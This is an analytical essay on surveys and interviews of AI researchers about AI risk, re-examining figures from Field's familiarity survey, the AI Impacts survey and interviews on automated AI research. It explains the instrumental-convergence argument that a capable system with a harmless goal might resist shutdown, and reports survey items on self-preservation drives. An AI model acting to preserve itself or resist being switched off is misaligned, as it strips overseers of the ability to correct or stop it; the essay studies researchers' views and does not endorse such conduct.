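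Unlike a survey, a signed statement shows that particular people with inside knowledge and influence hold a view, which may matter more to a government than the average opinion of the profession. It also lets those people identify each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If a hundred people would each slow down provided the others did, an anonymous poll could show that most of them are willing, but they still wouldn't know whom to rely on. Public signatures help with that, even if the signatories are a small minority.

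### Automating AI research

The signatories singled out automated AI development. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues had interviewed in 2025, 20 also named it among the most severe and urgent risks.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers counted a process as an intelligence explosion only if it ended up sustaining itself without people. The systems that might start one had to meet a much weaker requirement, which was to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Participants were then free to describe what they thought such systems would look like.

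Seventeen of the researchers described a similar path. AI tools first make researchers faster, with people checking the work. The systems then take over whole research tasks while people decide on the direction. Finally, the systems run the full research cycle, from idea to experiment to next idea. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck in this last stage and companies to try to remove them from the process. Predictions diverged about what would happen after that, and researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

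The academics' scepticism fits the views of the much larger group that answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023. The median respondent to that survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a serious possibility.

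The divide between companies and universities has at least two possible explanations. People at the companies may know more, because they use unreleased models and can see how much of the work those models already do. They may also have joined these companies because they believed in very fast progress, or have come to believe in it because everyone around them does. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and the groups were small and differed in seniority. Eleven participants worked or had worked as research scientists at leading AI companies, while the nine academics included five PhD students and only three professors.

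According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected the companies to keep their best research systems internal. The results section gives a lower figure. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected this, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The size of the majority therefore depends on how one counts the qualified answers.

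The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company wouldn't want its competitors to have a tool that speeds up research. Ten participants cited limited computing power. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using its chips for its own research than by serving customers. But ten participants thought companies need revenue and investors too badly to hold back their best products. A startup founder said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

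These expectations influenced what the participants wanted from governments and companies. Their most frequent concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress made in secret. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency, such as requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do. They were split over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming can still agree on transparency, because both sides would learn from it who was right. Red lines are harder to agree on because someone has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous enough to justify the response.

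The "20 of 25" figure has much the same weakness as the signatures as a measure of opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts at a training programme in AI safety. The team also invited critics of the idea and asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them. But researchers who consider the subject a waste of time are unlikely to have written about it, and even less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

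Discussing automated AI research at length may also have made participants more likely to call it one of the most urgent risks, and they could do so without ranking it above any other. The interviews are much better evidence of how informed people reason about the subject than of how many researchers share their views.

### How much effort safety deserves

Researchers agree more about safety research than about speed. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered the question in the AI Impacts survey said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it currently does. The share was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The increase since 2016 is too large to be chance, even though only 167 people answered that year. The two-point rise between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance, because the 2022 figure, from 263 people, has a margin of error of almost six points.

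The definition probably helped produce this agreement. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as any AI research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. A specialist in biased hiring software and a specialist in runaway superintelligence could both answer "more" while thinking of their own subjects. The 70% therefore doesn't show how many researchers want more work on the dangers of very advanced AI.

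Respondents also had to compare the priority they wanted with the current one, which changes over time. A researcher who always thinks that a tenth of AI research should be about safety will answer "much more" if she believes the actual share is 1%, may answer "more" if it rises to 5%, and will answer "about the same" at 10%. Safety received more attention in 2023, when two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity and governments began to discuss regulation. Yet the share of respondents who wanted more safety research barely changed. Some researchers may have raised the amount they considered right, while others may have thought that the attention had led to little research.

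The question doesn't mention a tradeoff, and it is easy to want more of something useful when nobody says what there would be less of. In its questions about Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, however, the team asked respondents to compare it with other problems in AI.

In 2023, 41% of respondents called the problem in this argument very important, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI (36% "harder" and 21% "much harder"). But respondents generally did not rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems. The pattern was the same in 2022, and the ratings for importance, difficulty and present value were all higher than in 2016.

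It may seem odd to call a problem very important and then not want to give it extra attention. The answers are consistent if respondents thought about what their work would achieve. Roughly,

value of a year's work = importance of the problem × share of it that a year's work would solve

If alignment is twice as important as another problem but a year's work on it makes only half as much progress, the two are equally valuable to work on. Respondents saw alignment as difficult, which may have lowered the value they placed on working on it. Some may also have accepted the standard objection that useful work has to wait until the dangerous systems exist.

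Difficulty can also be a reason to start early. The combined forecast in the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which was then 24 years away. If solving the alignment problem takes ten years, researchers could begin in 2037 and still finish by that date, but if it takes thirty, they should have begun in 2017. The same forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and anyone who wants to be prepared for that possibility can't put off the work, however long it takes. Whether researchers should work on alignment now depends on how long they expect it to take and how soon they expect to need the answer, and the survey didn't ask respondents to connect the two.

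About 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and only 20% thought it likely or very likely. This would require the AI to explain its decision-making correctly and in terms that people can understand.

Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", while only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". Of the respondents who were asked about priorities, 70% wanted more safety research. If the two groups were similar, at least 25% of researchers (70 + 55 − 100) both want more safety research and think people's concerns come largely from misunderstanding the field.

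## Measuring whether researchers know the safety arguments

Many AI researchers blame people's worries about AI on misunderstanding, but few surveys have checked whether researchers themselves know the arguments behind those worries. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, surveyed both AI researchers and the public but asked only the public how familiar they were with AI. Technical experience doesn't show that researchers know the safety arguments, because a person can train large models for years without reading anything about AI safety.

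### How Field's survey worked

The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people. Of these, 111 took part (about 10%). Most of the people on the email list had published at the NeurIPS conference. Field added around 100 PhD students in machine learning, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the project. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through this fellowship. Field ran the survey during the fellowship's summer programme and included an essay from June 2024 among the survey's readings, so the answers probably date from the second half of 2024.

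Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% worked on AI safety and 8.1% did something else. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, whereas no whole number of people out of all 111 respondents gives 66.3%. About 25 respondents therefore seem to have given no career, perhaps because they left early (only 87 reached the final third of the survey).

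That leaves about eight safety researchers, enough to affect the results in a sample this small. Suppose 21% of the whole sample said they knew a certain term well or fairly well, and all the safety researchers said they knew it well. The safety researchers would account for about 9 of those 21 percentage points, and the share among everyone else would be only 13%.

The consent form may also have influenced who took part, because it said the survey would assess participants' "familiarity with AI and AI safety concepts". Some people who knew nothing about safety may have stopped there, which would make the sample better informed than the people on the list.

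Respondents rated eight terms on a five-step scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Four terms came from reviews of the safety literature and four from Stanford courses in machine learning. Each set ranged from widely known to specialised terms, so that Field could compare safety terms with machine-learning terms of similar difficulty.

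The most specialised safety term was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to think, rather than what they say they want now. For example, if a smoker asks for a cigarette but also wishes she had never started smoking, an AI built on this proposal would give more weight to that wish than to her request.

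The machine-learning set began with "machine learning algorithms" and logistic regression, a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Empirical risk minimization came next, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. The most specialised term was Markov random fields, networks that represent how variables depend on one another.

### What respondents said they knew

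The table shows Field's results. The "know a little" column is 100% minus the other two groups. Field published only the lowest two steps for the machine-learning terms.

| Term | Know it well or a fair amount | Know a little | Never heard or only heard of it | Never heard or only heard of it, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% | 63% |
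| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | not published | not published | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | not published | not published | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | not published | not published | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | not published | not published | 41% | 44% |

The survey's best-known finding, stated in Field's abstract, is that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this is a mistake. That figure is the share who said they knew the concept well or a fair amount. Another 16% knew it a little. The remaining 63% either had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew no more than that. Field doesn't report these two groups separately, so the share who had heard of instrumental convergence could be anywhere from 37% to 100%.

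Field repeats the mistake in the discussion section and also writes there that only 8% had heard of coherent extrapolated volition. In the table, that share is at least 23%.

Other writers have repeated the figure from the abstract. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) calls it a "telling detail" and uses it to help explain why experts disagree about existential risk. The Right Questions' podcast episode *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) restates it as "only 21% had ever heard" of the idea. Both imply that 79% of experts had never heard of the term, but the true figure is at most 63% and probably lower. The general point still holds, because nearly two in three respondents said they barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" or didn't know it at all, while one in five said they knew it reasonably well.

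### A term from their own field

Respondents who don't know a term may still know the idea behind it. Among all respondents, 43% barely knew the machine-learning term "empirical risk minimization" or didn't know it at all, only 15 points fewer than for "scalable oversight" and 20 points fewer than for "instrumental convergence". But anyone who trains a neural network by reducing its average error on a set of examples is doing empirical risk minimization, so many of the 43% must use the method regularly without knowing its name.

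The gap is much wider among academics. Of this group, 26% barely knew empirical risk minimization, compared with 63% for scalable oversight and 70% for instrumental convergence. Since academics did so much better on the machine-learning term than the sample as a whole, most of the other respondents must have barely known it. Academics learn the term from courses and textbooks, but engineers can build working systems without it. Among people who know the technical vocabulary of machine learning, safety terms were therefore much less familiar.

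Most respondents seem to have missed the technical side of the safety literature as well as the philosophical side, since 23% knew scalable oversight reasonably well and 21% knew instrumental convergence reasonably well. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field back to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned into a technical agenda of five problems, including scalable oversight. If respondents didn't know safety terms mainly because the terms come from philosophy, which machine-learning researchers seldom read, they should have known scalable oversight far better than instrumental convergence.

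The more theoretical terms may also be going out of use. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 share may be unstable because some years had so few safety papers, but 0.6% is very little. Over the same period, work on attacking AI systems, defending them and limiting what they can do rose from 18% to 60%. A student who started reading safety papers in 2025 could learn a lot about defending chatbots against malicious users without seeing the term "instrumental convergence".

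### The word, the idea and the argument

Field's scale measures whether people recognise a term and how well they think they know it. People can know an idea without recognising the term, because the same idea can have several names. Writers have also discussed instrumental convergence as "basic AI drives", "instrumental incentives" and "power-seeking", so someone who has read a long report on power-seeking AI might honestly tell Field that they had never heard of instrumental convergence.

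Researchers can also know a term without knowing the safety argument behind it, because one word can stand for several ideas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that "alignment" can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society, and that "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of safeguards for AGI. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions and calls this work alignment could say that she knows the alignment problem well without ever having thought about systems more capable than the people supervising them, and some of the 47% may have done so.

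Understanding the argument requires more than knowing the term or the idea. A person who understands the argument for instrumental convergence can explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown, and why this doesn't apply to a chess program. Field didn't test this, but the survey did ask respondents to rate their agreement with the statement that self-preservation and control drives "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". 51% agreed, while at most 37% knew the term instrumental convergence even a little. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents (51 − 37) agreed with the statement but knew the term barely or not at all.

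These people may have worked out the idea themselves, read about it under another name or picked it up from films. Agreement with Field's statement is also a poor sign of understanding, because "spontaneously emerge" suggests that a drive appears by itself. The safety argument does not depend on such a drive, so a respondent who understood it well could have disagreed because of the wording.

Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 distinguish more clearly between knowing the term "AI alignment" and understanding the argument. Gates explained the alignment problem with the example of an AI chief executive whose instructions leave out some of what people care about. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the researchers called the argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. This shows that researchers can follow the argument without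 knowing the term, though it doesn't show that they knew the argument before the interview.

### Overclaiming

Field's figures depend on respondents' own ratings, and people sometimes claim to know things they don't. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and it needn't be dishonest. Many researchers know "instrumental variables" from statistics and talk about the "convergence" of a training run, so "instrumental convergence" may feel familiar the first time they see it. The meaning of "scalable oversight" is easy to guess from the words. Some experts may also be embarrassed to tick "never heard of it" several times in a survey about their own subject.

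A survey team can measure overclaiming by adding invented terms to the list, such as "recursive goal anchoring". Nobody can know an invented term, so anyone who claims to know it is overclaiming. If *c* is the share who claim to know the real term and *f* is the share who claim to know the invented one, an estimate of the share who really know the real term is

*k* = (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose 6% of Field's respondents had claimed to know an invented term, "recursive goal anchoring", well or a fair amount. The 21% for instrumental convergence would fall to (0.21 − 0.06) / 0.94, or about 16%. Claiming to know a little is easier, so 15% might have claimed to know the invented term at that level, and the 37% would fall to about 26%. The formula assumes that people who don't know the real term claim to know it as often as they claim to know the invented one. This is roughly true only if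 the two terms sound equally plausible. Field's list had no invented terms, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Some people underrate their own knowledge. A researcher who has read ten papers on a subject knows how many more there are, and so may choose "know a little" when someone who has read one blog post chooses "know a fair amount".

Still, Field's ratings must reflect some real familiarity with the terms. The safety researchers gave themselves higher scores than others for the safety terms and lower scores for difficult machine-learning terms, which is hard to explain if respondents were simply overrating themselves. In one group of AI experts, 41% said they barely knew Markov random fields, so embarrassment didn't stop many of them from giving low ratings.

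Invented terms detect false claims to know a word, but testing understanding requires a question with a right answer. For example:

*A system's only goal is to shorten a hospital's waiting list. According to the argument for instrumental convergence, why might it try to stop people from switching it off?*

The options could be that it has a survival instinct, that it has become conscious, that it has learned from science fiction how machines behave, or that the list will grow while it is off. The last answer is correct. Respondents only have to identify the argument, not judge whether it is sound, so a sceptic can get full marks. A test that treated agreement as knowledge would automatically find that sceptics know less.

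Bright people could work out the right answer without having come across the argument, so a survey should ask about familiarity first. Respondents who claim to know the term but choose the survival instinct as the answer are probably overclaiming. Those who have never heard the term but answer correctly either know the idea under another name or can work out the reasoning themselves. Field's survey can't distinguish these respondents from people who would find the idea baffling.

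Even a simple check of knowledge is useful. *My hobby*, a blog post about informal polls, describes a poll that asked Americans what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was known for, rather than only whether they had heard of him. In the poll, 36% correctly chose entrepreneur, 5% chose musician, actor or member of Congress, and 59% didn't know. If people who guessed were equally likely to pick any of the four answers, fewer than 2% of respondents guessed correctly, so the share who knew was close to 36%.

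The 2023 AI Impacts survey also suggests that people don't always notice or report their own confusion. Grace and colleagues let respondents answer "I don't understand" when rating how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. About 1,345 people saw these questions, and no more than 22 gave that answer for any one scenario. But in the questions about dates, 206 of 2,752 people gave logically impossible answers, such as a higher chance that a machine will exist within 10 years than within 20. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and some of the 206 may just have been careless.

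### Other evidence of what researchers had heard

Before Field's survey, the best evidence came from Gates, who asked interviewees whether they had heard of AI safety and what the term meant to them. In early 2022, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Researchers in computer vision were the least likely to have heard of safety. Those in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, were more likely than average to have heard of both. That makes sense, because they see systems exploit badly written rewards in their own experiments. Senior researchers were also more likely to know about alignment. These group differences are only suggestive, because the analysis compared many traits in fewer than 100 people, and some differences would appear by chance.

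In Field's survey, 67% knew the alignment problem at least a little. That is 26 points higher than the share who had heard of alignment in the Gates interviews, even though having heard of it is a looser standard. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in samples of this size. The safety researchers in Field's sample don't explain it either, because the share among academics was 70%. Both studies' samples consisted largely of people who had submitted papers to or published at leading machine-learning conferences. Some of the gap may come from the method, since Field's respondents ticked a box, while Gates could judge from what people said whether they had really come across a term. But awareness of alignment also very likely rose between the two studies, because ChatGPT came out in that time.

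In its survey, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about related subjects. In 2023, 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10.3% had given as much to its social impacts. These answers don't directly measure knowledge, since a researcher may have thought a lot about superintelligence without reading about it, or learned the main arguments from one lecture. Still, the low numbers suggest that few researchers had studied the subject closely.

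Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument about alignment instead of naming it, so respondents could judge it even if they had never heard the word "alignment". But their answers don't show how many already knew the argument. Adding a question from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* would have shown this. It asked how much people had "heard or read about arguments" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, with five answers from "nothing at all" to "expert level". A survey of researchers should ask this at the start. The event's organisers asked it only afterwards, when the arguments were fresh in everyone's mind, and people are bad at remembering how little they knew beforehand.

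In the simplest test, *My hobby* asked 38 people in the halls of the 2024 NeurIPS conference what the letters "AGI" stand for. This followed a bet with friends that half the people there wouldn't know what AGI was. Only 24 (63%) could answer. Most of the others said they didn't know, while a few guessed, with answers such as "artificial generative intelligence" and, from one person, "Amazon general intelligence".

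Some readers doubted this result and suggested that sceptics might have refused to explain a term they regard as hype. The pollster replied that the question was only what the letters in AGI stood for, not what the term means, and that the people who said no looked confused rather than dismissive. With 38 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The pollster also sampled whoever walked past, which at a conference of that size includes recruiters and first-year students.

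Even the top of that range, 78%, is low for one of the most common abbreviations in public discussion of AI. If more than a fifth of conference-goers couldn't expand "AGI", Field's figure of 47% for knowing the alignment problem well or fairly well seems too high for typical NeurIPS authors. The people who answered Field's email were probably more interested in safety than most, or some of them overstated what they knew, or both.

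### Whether the 2024 figures still hold

AI risk has received far more publicity since Field's respondents gave their answers, and few AI researchers can have missed it. In September 2026, Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence. National television news also covered the subject, in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). By the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's national survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

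A headline about a 10% chance of extinction doesn't explain why a machine whose only goal is to shorten a waiting list might resist shutdown. The publicity has therefore probably raised awareness of some of Field's four terms more than others. Many more researchers will have come across the word "alignment", so the 47% may well be too low by now. Familiarity with scalable oversight may also have risen, because AI systems now do more work that people can't easily check. Instrumental convergence could have spread more slowly, since journalists can describe the danger without using the term. There is little reason to think that coherent extrapolated volition is better known than it was, especially as so little safety research is now theoretical.

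These are guesses, and a repeat of the survey could test them. It would need a new sample, because Field collected no personal information and can't contact the same people again. The new survey should draw on the same kind of list, ask about the same eight terms and publish the results for all five steps of the scale, which would show how many respondents have heard of instrumental convergence. It should also recruit and report safety researchers separately, so that the number of them who take part doesn't affect the overall results.

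The machine-learning terms would then serve as a control. If the share who barely know instrumental convergence fell from 63% to 45% while the share for empirical risk minimization stayed at 43%, that would suggest safety ideas had spread. If both shares fell by 18 points, it would be more likely that the new survey had reached people who were better read or more willing to claim knowledge.

Even a very large new survey could not detect a small change, because Field's survey had only 111 respondents. Its figure of 37% for those who knew instrumental convergence at least a little has a margin of error of about nine points. A new result of 43% could therefore mean that knowledge had spread, or that Field's sample happened to include too many people who had never come across the term. A result of 55% would be clear evidence of a change, provided that overclaiming, measured with invented terms,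 had not increased. Overclaiming could increase because, after two years of headlines, more researchers may feel that they ought to know these terms.

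## Whether knowing the arguments goes with more concern

In Field's survey, people who knew the safety terms better tended to take the risks more seriously. The more familiar respondents were with "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1). Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight" well or a fair amount, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Of those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

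The correlation between knowing the arguments and being concerned is weak, and a handful of safety researchers could account for most of it. Field nonetheless concludes that some scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". If so, teaching researchers the arguments should change many minds.

### Tools and agents

Field asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two clusters.

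Field calls one cluster "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that operators can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer safety terms. People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", saw advanced AI as more like a new species than ordinary software. They expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

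Views on the off switch also varied with how soon people wanted AGI. Respondents who said "We should never build AGI" gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 1.8, while those who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4.

Field writes in the abstract that the experts cluster into these two viewpoints, but the correlations group statements, not people. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with statements from both clusters, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (43 + 77 − 100 = 20). These views are compatible, because a person can think the risks are exaggerated and still want researchers to guard against them.

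### How strong the link is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one answer that is associated with the other. Here (−0.23)² is 0.053, so familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variance in whether people think the risks are overstated.

The effect is also small in points on the rating scale. Each step up in familiarity goes with a change in agreement of *r*·σ*y*/σ*x*, where σ*y* and σ*x* are the standard deviations (the spread of answers) of agreement and familiarity. Field reports a standard deviation of 1.19 for agreement. The published percentages suggest about 1.3 for familiarity, assuming that respondents divided evenly between the steps that Field combined. Each step therefore goes with 0.23 × 1.19 / 1.3 = 0.21 points less agreement. Over the four steps from never having heard of the term to knowing it well, the expected rating falls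 by about 0.8 points, from roughly 3.4 to 2.6, and both ratings are close to the neutral answer of 3.

The 15% and 41% for the off switch reflect a link of the same strength, although they look more dramatic. Converted into a correlation between two yes-or-no answers, they also give about −0.23. Only about 20 to 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or a fair amount, so the 15% is three or four people.

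With 90 to 110 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.23 correlation runs from about −0.4 to just below zero, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero. Field also had twenty pairs of questions to choose from, since each of four safety terms could be paired with each of five key beliefs. If none of the pairs were related, about one would still be statistically significant by chance.

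However, the true link could be stronger than it looks, because single survey questions measure knowledge and opinion imprecisely, which weakens the observed correlation. If only 70% of the variance in each answer reflected real differences between people, the underlying correlation would be −0.23 / 0.7, or about −0.33. Familiarity would then account for 11% of the variance in opinion.

Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of the risk. But the correlation was −0.23, which is too weak to call strong and is below the 0.25 minimum for showing a link in Field's own diagram of related beliefs.

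### How seven people could produce the correlation

Safety researchers know the safety terms from their work and are worried about the risks, so even the eight or so in Field's survey could create a correlation between familiarity and concern across the whole sample. Seven of the eight apparently rated the statements, because all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). The table gives Field's averages for seven of the nine statements.

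| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
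| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On whether the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3. Suppose that familiarity and opinion were completely unrelated among the safety researchers, and also among everyone else. The whole sample would still show a correlation of

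*r* = *p*(1 − *p*)·Δ*x*·Δ*y* / (σ*x*·σ*y*)

where *p* is the share of safety researchers, Δ*x* is the gap between their average familiarity and other people's, and Δ*y* is the same gap for agreement. Field's figures give *p* = 0.08, Δ*y* = −1.7 and σ*y* = 1.19. The other two inputs are assumptions. One is σ*x* = 1.3, as before. The other is Δ*x* = 2.5, which would be right if safety researchers averaged about 3.7 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4 and everyone else about 1.2. The result is

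*r* = 0.08 × 0.92 × 2.5 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.20

Seven or eight people could therefore produce nearly all of the −0.23, depending on how much better they knew the term. If Δ*x* were only 1.5, they would produce about half of it, −0.12.

If this is what happened, the size of the correlation depends largely on how many safety researchers Field recruited. On the same assumptions, the correlation would have been about −0.4 with 30 safety researchers in the sample and close to zero with none.

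The off-switch gap shrinks in the same way. Seven ratings with an average of 1.29 add up to 9. None of the seven people can have agreed with the statement, because agreeing means a rating of at least 4, which would leave at most 5 points for the other six ratings, and the lowest rating is 1. If all seven knew scalable oversight well or a fair amount, leaving them out raises the 15% to between 21% and 23%, while the 41% stays the same. A gap of that size could well be chance when the smaller group has fewer than 20 people.

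The link may still exist among other researchers. Field could settle whether the safety researchers produced the overall link by calculating the correlation within each group, especially among the academics. But there were fewer than 60 academics, so the result would be too imprecise to support strong conclusions about academics in general.

The safety researchers' ratings also cast doubt on whether knowing the argument for instrumental convergence made them worried. If it had, they should have agreed much more than the academics with its conclusion, that advanced AIs will tend to preserve themselves. Yet they rated that statement only about a third of a point higher, while the two groups differed by more than a point and a half on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AIs off. The statement's full wording says that the drives will "spontaneously emerge", which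 may have made some safety researchers less willing to agree. If the wording doesn't explain the small difference, their concern must come mostly from something besides this argument.

### Four explanations

Suppose a larger survey confirmed that researchers who know the arguments are more concerned. There would still be at least four possible reasons.

Learning the safety arguments may make researchers more concerned. For example, a researcher might assume that only a malicious machine would resist being switched off, then become worried after reading that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist. If this is common, people who know the arguments should be more concerned among academics as well as safety researchers, and among those who didn't choose to learn the arguments, such as students on a compulsory course. Showing researchers the arguments in an experiment should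 also raise their concern.

**Concern leads people to read.** Someone alarmed by a new model looks up what safety researchers have written and picks up their vocabulary, while someone who thinks the subject is nonsense never does. If so, a team that questioned the same people every year would find that the worried ones later learned more terms, but that learning the terms didn't make anyone more worried. The compulsory course would have no effect on concern.

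The link between knowing the safety arguments and being concerned may come from a third factor, such as how soon researchers expect AGI. A researcher who thinks it is close has reason both to read about the dangers and to fear them. The safety researchers in Field's sample were much less inclined than the others to call AGI too far away to worry about, and more inclined to think that existing methods can produce it. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI doesn't reliably make people cautious.

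Community and job could have the same effect. A student whose friends work on AI safety will hear both the terms and the worries from them. A taste for abstract argument could also produce the link. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, based on the failures of existing systems, from a philosophical one, based on thought experiments about very advanced systems. People who like the philosophical approach are more likely to read about instrumental convergence and more likely to find it convincing. If one of these factors explains the link, the link should disappear among people who are alike in that respect, such as academics who all expect AGI at about the same time.

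**Differences in who responds can create a false link between knowledge and concern.** Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers know the arguments, and that 40% of both the informed and the uninformed are concerned. If 30% of the people who are both informed and concerned reply to a survey, but only 10% of everyone else, the replies come from 24 informed people who are concerned, 12 informed people who aren't, 32 uninformed people who are and 48 who aren't. Among respondents, 67% of the informed are concerned, compared with 40% of the uninformed, even though knowledge and concern are unrelated among the 1,000 researchers.

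The false link appears only if informed people who are worried are especially keen to reply, or if informed sceptics are especially likely not to. If concern instead doubled a person's chance of replying, whatever they knew, the concerned share would rise to 57% in both groups. There is some anecdotal evidence that informed, worried people are keener to reply. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace says that safety researchers are probably more likely to take her survey, and that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

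Self-selection may also partly explain why the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers did. If self-selection explains the link between knowledge and concern, the link should be weaker in a survey that pays all participants and leaves its topic out of the invitation.

### People who had thought more about the subject

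In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but didn't test their familiarity with safety terms. Each answer option came with an example, such as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" for "a lot" and "It has come up in conversation a few times" for "a little". On the explicit extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among those who chose "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who chose "a little" or "very little".

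One table in the paper's appendix shows a much larger difference for the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence. In that table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought more put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less.

The 71% can't be right. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median would be above 10%, but the next table shows a median of 5% for both groups. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the overall total. Of the 2,704 people who answered this question, 38%, or about 1,030, gave at least 10%. The two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving only about 30 among the other 970 respondents.

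In the same table, 41% of those who had thought more and 68% of those who had thought less gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance. This also contradicts the medians, which were 15% and 10%. The 41% was probably swapped with the 71% reported for extremely bad outcomes. If so, the correct shares for those who had thought more and less are 41% and 34% for extremely bad outcomes, and 71% and 68% for extremely good ones. These figures are consistent with the overall 38%, and with the medians if the table also counts people who answered exactly 10%. Anyone could check this against the survey's public data.

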